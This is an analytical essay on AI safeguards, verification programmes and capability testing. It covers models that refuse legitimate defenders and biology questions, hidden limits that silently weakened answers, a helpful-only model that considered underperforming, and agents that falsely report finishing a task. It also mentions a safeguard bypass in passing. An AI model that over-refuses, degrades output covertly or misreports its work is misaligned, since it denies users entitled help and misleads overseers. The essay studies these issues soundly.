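Access can depend on government approval as well as a developer's own checks. After Mythos 5 became unavailable in June, Anthropic needed the US government's approval to restore it, and restored it first for a set of US organisations. Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organisations at first, while Anthropic worked with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

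### What Anthropic asks of security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with one level of access, which covered certain models in its less capable Opus and Sonnet lines. In a September approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards on their accounts to allow the uses they had described.

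In October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026) as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security staff, infrastructure operators, maintainers of open-source software, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is simulated attack | Organisations with authority to test critical systems such as power grids |
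| What it unlocks | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | The same work on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Also professional standing and stricter security, including background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access isn't enough; the US government takes part in the review |
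| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

A testing firm can show professional standing with a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or an accreditation from a recognised body. An in-house team must supply evidence of its employer's security programme and its own skills, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants attest to most of the security controls themselves, but Anthropic's software enforces some by keeping access off until the settings comply.

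Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about virology is subject to the same safeguards as anyone else. Anthropic warns members that the safeguards may still wrongly flag work their tier allows.

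By default, members may use their access only on their own organisation's code and systems. A firm that wants to work for clients needs a separate approval for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review its work, and clients receive only the finished product. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers send the model their own instructions, because approving one would in effect let the firm choose who gets access.

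### Access for biologists

Anthropic took longer to introduce vetting for biologists. In late August it still limited professional researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

Anthropic designed the programme's safeguards for professional research and development, so members can get help with the research tasks that Fable 5.2 still diverts. Its other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, stay in place. The 30-day data retention that began with Fable 5 also applies to Mythos models by default. Eligible customers who already have *zero data retention*, an agreement that Anthropic will store none of their traffic, can keep it for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions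 this exception only for the cyber programme.

### Astra's testers and its high-risk users

OpenAI loosens Astra's safeguards for some users and tightens them for others. After starting with a small group of testers, it planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber functions to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from risky accounts.

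In terms of the blocking rule, OpenAI raises its estimate of *p* for a suspicious account and lowers it for a vetted one. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards.

OpenAI notes that Astra's scores for turning recently disclosed browser flaws into working attacks come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, not the default one. That suggests Daybreak Blue members can get help writing exploits, which Anthropic reserves for its upper two tiers. But OpenAI doesn't say in its launch posts who qualifies for Daybreak Blue or how it decides that an account is high risk. A defender can't tell from the posts whether to expect access, and a user OpenAI considers high risk may never learn why the model keeps refusing.

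OpenAI accepts that the restriction will also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### Waiting, identity papers and stored data

People who defend computer systems can't always predict when they will need help. In late May 2026, the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to explain part of a malicious program that was targeting Claude Code itself. The tool refused and linked to the Cyber Verification Program. A decision from the program takes two days, which is a long time during a break-in.

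Anthropic can reply that organisations should apply before an emergency, and that reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts don't require approval. That is a fair answer for a company with a security department, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may not learn that the programme exists until the model refuses a request. Applicants for the higher tiers can at least use a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it.

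Individuals have to show an original government document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and its contract allows it to use them only for verification and fraud prevention. This keeps the documents out of Anthropic's own systems, but someone could still steal them from Persona. Security researchers who publish under a pseudonym have to reveal their identity to at least two companies.

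For many businesses, the hardest condition to meet has been data retention. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. By July, Anthropic let API customers (those who connect to Claude through their own software) with such an agreement join if they set up a separate workspace where it could store the traffic. The current rules also let organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos use the programme internally without anything being stored.

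The developer keeps the logs because it vets users only once, and misuse could begin at any time afterwards. If the classifiers block less, the developer needs another way to notice that a trusted user has started misusing the model. Anthropic keeps most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies use Claude, out of the programme because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings.

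The exception is harder to defend. A customer with both an exemption and programme access has weaker live safeguards and no stored record, so the original vetting has to prevent nearly all the misuse that the other layers would have caught. Anthropic may have good reason to trust these customers, and it plans to replace the arrangement once they can hold the logs in their own cloud storage. Until then, it depends more on its judgment of a few organisations.

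### Who can't get in

Vetting favours applicants whose credentials are easy to check. Independent researchers can obtain Defense Access but neither of the higher tiers, however skilled they are. Small testing firms can seek Red Team Access without formal accreditation, but they must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and provide a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A new firm may struggle to win the clients it needs for a reference without the tools its established competitors already have.

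In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it also considers the laws where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. An early partner therefore keeps the strongest access, while a similar organisation that applies later, particularly one outside the United States, faces a review with no deadline.

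Supporters of trusted access can say that the developer treats the testers it excludes like any other strangers because it has no evidence that would lower *p* for them, and that this isn't an accusation. That is a reasonable way to limit misuse. But an honest tester in a country Anthropic distrusts may be no more dangerous than one in Ohio, and that tester's customers need protection just as much. If attackers can get similar help elsewhere, excluding such testers may leave the places with the fewest defenders further behind.

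A developer can reduce this drawback by sharing a strong model's results without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security product, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. A small company can use it to find flaws in its own code without being able to ask Mythos to attack somebody else's. Managed services also spread the benefit, since one approved firm can protect many clients. Neither approach helps much with work that needs a person to direct the model step by step, such as investigating an unfamiliar intrusion.

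### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A developer vets people and organisations, but the model receives requests from accounts, which can be stolen. Suppose only one in 100,000 of the vetted members' own requests is malicious, but thieves send one in 5,000 of the requests from members' accounts. The overall chance of malice is then about one in 4,800. That is above the cut-off of one in 10,000, so the developer should go back to blocking, even though it judged the members well.

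This explains why many of the programme's rules concern account security. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login, and organisations must replace *API keys*, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, members must use login methods that resist fake sign-in pages, and they can no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require organisations to use devices they control and to limit where their networks can send data.

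Caps on the number of users make sharing harder. In the Claude Console, the control panel for API customers, every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default cap and, on Anthropic's Team plan, applies to everyone in the organisation, including people who do no security work. This is convenient, but it gives a thief more accounts to target.

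Dishonest members are a harder problem, because certificates and business records are much better evidence of competence and identity than of intentions. People who want dangerous help also have an especially strong reason to apply. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, instead of one in 1,000, the check in the earlier example would leave odds of about one in 9,400, and the developer should still refuse. Using an estimate of *p* for the general public can therefore make a programme look safer than it is.

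Developers' main answer is that a member risks more by misusing a model than an anonymous user does. Anthropic knows who its members are, normally keeps their traffic, and can narrow or withdraw their access. This should deter a professional with a career to lose, but it will do less to deter someone working for a government that would protect them. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states can supply applicants with real laboratories and qualifications.

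### The scientists who hid where they were

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several users that year whose activity looked close to bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a *New York Times* account, reports that the users had got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. One was in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, but appeared to be in the United States and used an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

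In one case, a scientist wanted help drafting a grant proposal to modify chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, and to study traits such as how it spreads and evades immunity. Researchers can have legitimate reasons for such work. Anthropic could not establish whether anyone involved meant harm, and closed the accounts because they combined sensitive research with concealment.

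The case supports the argument for looking at the person. The text of a grant proposal did not settle the question, and Anthropic acted on evidence about who was asking and what they had hidden. But that evidence was weaker than it sounds, because any scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, whatever they plan to do with it. Hiding the purpose is more suspicious, though a researcher tired of false alarms might also reword a request to avoid another one. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, notes that the disclosure "met some skepticism".

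Tom's Guide doesn't report that any of these users had passed through a verification programme, so the case is not evidence that vetted scientists abuse their access. It does show a weakness in the ordinary account checks, which an automatically generated account had passed. The platform is a separate problem, because when an intermediary passes on requests from many researchers, the developer may know a good deal about the intermediary but nothing about the virologist. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its cyber programme by requiring approval for each outside service.

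A verification programme would probably have stopped the user with the automatically generated account, who would have needed a real identity to apply. It might have been less effective against a virologist at a recognised institute who applied from a permitted country and described a plausible vaccine project. The virologist could truthfully answer every question about their name, employer and qualifications, so the developer would have to rely on monitoring to discover that the project had another purpose.

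## The case for blocking less

Verification programmes help only the people who apply and pass. Everyone else faces the safeguards set for the general public, which critics think are too strong because developers mostly measure what they stop. On most safety benchmarks, a refusal has counted as a success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Critics want developers to also count the legitimate users who get blocked, especially those who defend computer systems, treat patients or do research. They also point out that a determined attacker can switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

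The argument is strongest in cybersecurity. So far *C*, the cost of refusing a harmless user, has mostly stood for annoyance and lost time, but refusing a defender can also leave a hole in a system that an attacker then uses. Suppose that answering an attacker raises the chance of a break-in by *u*, that refusing a defender raises it by *q*, and that a break-in does damage *D* in either case. If *p* is the chance that the user is malicious, blocking is the better choice when

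*puD* > (1 − *p*)*qD*

The damage cancels, which leaves

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *q* / *u*

If an answer raises an attacker's chance of breaking in by 10 percentage points and a refusal raises a defender's risk of a break-in by 0.1 points, the developer should block only when the odds that the request is malicious exceed 1 to 100. This threshold would stay the same if every break-in did ten times as much damage. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, *u* falls and the developer should block even less.

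### Student defenders and their refused requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often models refuse defenders. The paper comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. It analyses 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students had permission for what they were doing, so every refusal was a false alarm.

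The exchanges involved three models from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The table shows their combined rates.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
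| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

The models refused requests with attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as other requests. But the reported percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words, and that these requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Most of the refusals would therefore remain even if a developer made its model ignore the words entirely.

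Campbell and colleagues found further evidence of this when they tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a predictor that used only attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to attacks, which include much of a defender's work.

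The models more often refused students who explained that they had permission. When the researchers removed these explanations and kept the technical content, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to have permission, so a model has good reason not to trust the claim. This means an honest student can't prove permission by stating it, and the developer has to check authorisation outside the conversation. The largest apparent effect was for requests that combined a claim of permission with attack words. The models refused half of these, but judging by the other percentages, there were only about ten.

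The evidence about vocabulary is weaker. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but the 2.72 figure comes from comparing different requests from the competition. Their published rewriting instructions removed claims of permission and left attack words in place. So some of the gap could exist because students used attack words when they asked for riskier things.

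### How the study counted refusals

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal", but in the study itself the figure also includes answers too vague to use and deflections, such as advice to consult a professional.

A program identified all of these refusals by searching the models' answers for set phrases, such as "could be used for" and "potentially harmful". A complete explanation of a piece of malware could easily contain one of these phrases and be counted as a refusal, while a vague answer with none of them would be counted as help. This method may have inflated the refusal rates for malware analysis and system hardening, since a good answer on those subjects has to mention danger.

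To check the program, three of the researchers read 200 answers. They classified 35% as refusals, while the program had classified 50% as refusals. Applying the same correction to the whole set would lower its refusal rate from 12.2% to about 8.5%. This estimate is rough because the sample can't be typical of the whole set, given how much higher the program's refusal rate was in the sample.

The students were all honest, but the models had no way to verify that. One student asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application in a network. From a stranger, that request could well be the start of a break-in, and a developer following the blocking rule might be right to refuse it. The study shows how often defenders went without help, but refusing an honest user isn't always a bad decision.

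Developers have also since replaced all three models, none of which had the classifiers used with Fable 5. Earlier tests of unnecessary refusals, such as OR-Bench and part of CyberSecEval 2, are even older and used artificial questions. Campbell and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that developers can block many defenders without noticing, but it doesn't reliably show how many they block now.

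### Fable 5 and school biology

The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more recent, small test from soon after Fable 5's launch. The test used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
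|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test ran in Claude Code, where each blocked question returned an error instead of an answer from a weaker model, so one biology question could halt an automated task.

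The gap between high-school biology and virology is small enough to be chance. The zero for computer security is not very reassuring, because 15 questions can't rule out a true rate of up to about 18%, and exam questions are very different from a defender's request to find a flaw in some code. The biology result is clear, but Anthropic later confirmed that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", so the result doesn't reveal a malfunction. The test is also out of date, because the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

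Users ran into the same barrier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was switched to a weaker model, though the same question soon went through. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, posted that it had refused to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research and called it "as useless as before". NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects similar posts, though one user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer along with the warning.

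People chose these screenshots because they were absurd, so the screenshots don't show how often false alarms happened. But even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Safeguards have also disrupted professional work. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user describes running into safeguards with a question about vaccine design and asks whether models could recognise good intentions. In a more serious case, The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. This would be among the most harmful false alarms reported if it delayed work on the outbreak, but only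 a nuisance if the researchers got the answer from a colleague five minutes later.

### Defenders who went elsewhere

The clearest case of a model refusing to help during a real attack comes from Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Bianco (2026) reports in *The safety penalty* that the company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the break-in, and that switching to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, delayed the company's response. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, is retelling another company's experience and does not estimate the delay.

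Bianco calls this kind of friction the "safety penalty". He thinks it used to be worth accepting, since the best cloud models were far ahead of the models that organisations could run themselves. As that gap closes and the filters on models such as Fable become stricter, defenders get less in return. He advises them to track how often their model refuses and to keep another one ready. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting models that organisations can run themselves, but a hospital or town council probably could not.

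Less urgent work runs into the same difficulty. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) recounts how its author, an engineer, asked Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a product he was building. Claude Code found one that needed a single changed line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for verification, but objected to the wait, the identity check and the data storage. He used another downloadable model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. The safeguards lost Anthropic some of his goodwill and would not have stopped an attacker who made the same switch.

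Other prominent complaints from security researchers were mainly about the US government. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter against the June order restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government issued the order after Amazon's researchers found a bypass that got Fable to write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these to understand flaws and check their repairs.

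Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued on her company's website that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. In her view, removing this ability would inevitably make a model worse at fixing flaws and checking the fixes.

Anthropic partly agreed with her, saying it did not expect its safeguards to block all routine, low-risk defensive work. But the classifier it trained against Amazon's technique fits her argument, because it caused more false alarms in ordinary coding until later versions reduced them.

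### The limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when a classifier for biology or cybersecurity diverted their requests, but at first Anthropic did not tell users when it intervened in some work on AI itself. In the 319-page system card released at launch on June 9, Anthropic explained that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models. An engineer who asked for help with the infrastructure to train such a model might get a deliberately worse answer without being told.

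Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It defended them as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use. Understanding AI took "developers" here to mean rivals, especially in China.

Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and argued that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen suspicions that companies use talk of safety to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for such research, so the technology would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI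 scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve building AI.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10 and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and customers who connect through their own software would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction itself remained, though Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought Anthropic should drop it.

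Anthropic had a technical reason for the secrecy, which Willison reproduces. When users can see a safeguard act, attackers can keep changing a request until the warning disappears, so the safeguard has to withstand a lot of probing. Attackers learn less from a hidden safeguard, so a developer can target it more narrowly, release it sooner and cause fewer false alarms.

This is an advantage, but a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service gets 10 million requests a day. A hidden limit weakens 0.03% of the answers, or 3,000, and a visible safeguard would have to divert ten times as many requests, or 30,000. With the loss of 0.2 per fallback used earlier, the visible safeguard's total loss is 6,000. Someone who trusts a weakened answer, however, may lose days before finding the fault. If the average loss per weakened answer is 3, the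 hidden limit's total loss is 9,000.

The hidden limit also affects people whose answers were fine. If one user in 1,000 now wastes effort worth 1 checking whether Anthropic has weakened an answer, that adds about 10,000. Researchers who test the model can't tell whether a low score reflects its ability or the limit. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so outsiders had no way to check the 0.03% figure.

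The case for secretly giving worse answers is stronger in weapons research, where a bad answer could waste a malicious person's time. But a classifier can't reliably distinguish a poisoner from a doctor treating a poisoning, and a doctor who unknowingly receives worse advice could harm a patient. Developers should at least tell users when they are not getting the model's normal answer, which they can do without explaining what triggered the classifier.

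The reversal covered only one kind of hidden intervention. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had restricted some suspicious accounts to older models (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). OpenAI likewise makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. In these cases the developer has evidence about a particular user, and explaining it could help that user avoid detection next time. But the developer could be wrong, and an honest user who is never told has no reason to appeal.

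### Unequal harms

Developers reply that critics are comparing harms of very different sizes. A biology student who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 loses a little, but a malicious user who gets help with a pathogen might start an epidemic. Anthropic gave this reason for blocking so much of biology. The earlier argument for starting with broad blocks also applies, because a developer can remove a block later but cannot reverse a catastrophe.

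To include this in the rule, let *D_r* be the damage that can follow from a refusal and *D_a* the damage from an attack. Blocking is then better when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*q* / *u*) × (*D_r* / *D_a*)

In the cyber example, the two harms are equal, and the developer should block when the odds of malice exceed one in 100. If an epidemic would be 100,000 times as bad as the harm from refusing a biology question, the cut-off falls to one in 10 million. At that level, even a safeguard that blocks nearly every biology question can be reasonable.

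So the developers' reply works much better for biology than for most of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders are often fighting over the same systems. In cybersecurity, it applies fully only to the worst attacks, such as one that shuts down a power grid. It is also weaker in biology when the person asking is responding to an outbreak, because a delay at the Centers for Disease Control could contribute to the same kind of harm the barrier is meant to prevent.

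The harm from overblocking also can't always be reversed. Anthropic could retrain its biology classifier in August, but that didn't help any doctor who had needed an answer in June. In an emergency, a block can do harm as permanent as an attack's, though usually much smaller.

### What neither side has measured

Nobody has good figures for *q* or *u*. The competition could have provided evidence on *q*, because it gave every team a score. Campbell and colleagues describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its score but don't report the result. Without it, a refusal that made a team lose its network counts the same as one that a student got around by asking again. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, since weaker teams may ask for different kinds of help. Refusals might hinder automated defenders more than they hindered the students, because an agent that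 can't rephrase a request may leave a system exposed and still report that it has finished.

Developers can count the requests they block but not the attacks they prevent. Leong describes five cases from Anthropic's September report on suspected misuse in biology. One is the chikungunya grant proposal, whose author was affiliated with a military research institute and turned to less restricted models after Claude refused. The safeguards clearly hindered the author, but Anthropic doesn't know the author's intentions, so it can't tell whether it delayed a weapon, a vaccine or neither.

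Reading a random sample of blocked requests would help a little in judging whether a safeguard is too strong. If independent experts read 300 and found nothing harmful, the share of all blocked requests that are harmful would probably be below 1%. This would not prove that the safeguard was too strong, because preventing one epidemic could be worth wrongly blocking thousands of requests.

An experiment could measure *q* more directly. The organisers of a defence competition could randomly give some teams a model with its public safeguards and others the same model with the safeguards for vetted users, then compare how many break-ins each group suffered and how quickly it recovered. Students in a competition differ from a hospital's security staff, but the comparison would measure how much the safeguards hurt defence, which counting refusals cannot do. To estimate *u*, a developer has to find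 out how much the unguarded model would help an attacker.

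## What tests with the safeguards removed can show

Developers run many of their tests on the helpful-only version of a model to estimate how much it would help an attacker, because refusals in the public version would hide what the model can do. The results describe the case where the safeguards fail completely, for example because someone finds a universal jailbreak or steals the weights. People need this estimate whatever their view of how strong safeguards should be. Supporters of capability levels compare it with a threshold, and critics of over-blocking need it to argue that attackers gain little from an answer.

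A helpful-only model differs slightly from the model the public uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that experts and trial participants mostly worked with an early helpful-only version, while the finished Mythos 5 did the tasks it was unlikely to refuse. Anthropic didn't compare the two versions directly but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. On a small share of the dangerous biology tasks, even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming.

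In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September models, Anthropic says it suspects that some weaknesses its experts found, such as over-optimistic planning, were worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. This made the company modestly less confident in its conclusions. If the company is right, the test didn't establish an upper limit on the help available, because an attacker with a bypass that left the finished model's abilities intact might get better help than the testers did.

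### Getting the most out of a model

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers give it the tools an attacker could use, let it try repeatedly, and have people who know both the subject and the model write its instructions. If a model succeeds at a task once in ten tries, someone who makes ten independent tries has a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated tries help an attacker most when each failure takes little time or money and is easy to recognise, as when a program fails to break into a test machine. In biology, finding out whether a single plan works may take weeks in a laboratory.

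Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little time or information. In one test, Anthropic had models study measurements of RNA sequences and then design better sequences. Mythos 5 had two hours in the first round. In the second, it had 24 hours and reports on eight attempts by an earlier model, and it improved on every measure except one.

A high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that the ability is missing. Completing a hard task shows that the model can do it, unless it saw the answer in training. But a model may fail even if it has the ability, because the testers wrote poor instructions, supplied broken tools or gave up too soon. Even if it fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level.

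Anthropic's own results include such falsely low scores. The company found that faulty tool calls had affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8, although correcting them barely changed the scores. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Anthropic's preset mark of 0.80, while two earlier models scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points under the grading scheme. Someone who relied on the preset mark would have concluded that Mythos 5 lacked an ability the earlier models had.

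### Exam questions and expert ratings

The cheapest tests to run are sets of questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, whose multiple-choice questions include images from laboratory work, human experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. This is good evidence that the model knows a lot of virology, but weak evidence that a beginner could use it, because experts wrote the questions and a beginner might not know what to ask.

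Small differences between scores are also unreliable. When Anthropic updated its version of this test, the score of its Opus 5 model fell from 59% to 55% and that of Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. The company doesn't consider the changes meaningful, and a developer couldn't use gaps this small to decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

In expert red-teaming of this kind, specialists try to develop a dangerous scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts in the world could offer. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

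The experts disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 equal or worse. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people use the model. Testers of both Mythos models found that the models gave better help to people with more expertise, who knew how to phrase a question and when to challenge an answer. But there are too few ratings to separate that effect from differences in the raters' taste or strictness. The experts also rated plans on paper, and a plan that convinces a specialist can still fail in practice.

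### Virus shells and a 32-step break-in

Tests in which the model does a piece of work, often as an agent with software tools, rely less on opinion. One of Anthropic's tests involves adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry DNA into patients' cells in gene therapy. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied 1,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, and the model had to estimate the probability that each would assemble properly. The variants were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

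Each model had up to 24 hours, a powerful processor and no internet access, and could submit its predictions only once. The score was the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Anthropic ran every model eight times under each of five conditions. In one, the model could only reason. In another, it could use ESM-2, a specialised protein model. In the other three, it could train its own protein model on different collections of public data.

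Anthropic decided in advance that a result would be notable if a model's reasoning alone beat a simple use of ESM-2. Mythos 5 met that threshold, but so did every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward, so it no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. How the models handled misleading data was more informative. One of the public datasets described a different type of the virus, and earlier models did worse with it than without it. Mythos 5's scores held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

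That result is impressive, but the task is narrow. Anthropic calls the ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new viral shells. Predicting whether a harmless virus will assemble is the simplest part of a much larger problem, which includes how the virus travels through the body and enters cells. No people took the test for comparison.

Tests in cybersecurity can be much more realistic. The UK's AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

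A small gain in reliability could explain this improvement. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to get about 96.3% of steps right to finish three times in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six times in ten. At 90% per step, it would finish only 3.4% of the time, and ten attempts would probably all fail. Testers could therefore see only failures from a model that was fairly close to succeeding. Measuring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, gives them an earlier warning.

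Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But three complete break-ins are enough to show that the ability exists. The risk to a real company depends partly on its defenders, who might notice an intruder after the first failed attempt and prevent the next nine.

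### Trials that compare people

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do a task, which is what developers most want to know. They compare people who attempt the task with the model to people who attempt it without. Random assignment matters because otherwise the more skilled people might end up in the same group.

Anthropic used trials of this kind before it launched Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) describes tests of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert red-teaming, virology tasks and question sets. Based on all these results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them.

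The trials for Mythos 5 were small. In one, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, but that group was so small that one person's poor result could change the comparison. In another trial, five teams each planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

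The result that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams with one, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

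With only six teams, this could easily be luck. If the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not a measured difference. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and the two specialist teams narrowly outscored the three generalist ones. Still, the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

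### 153 beginners in a laboratory

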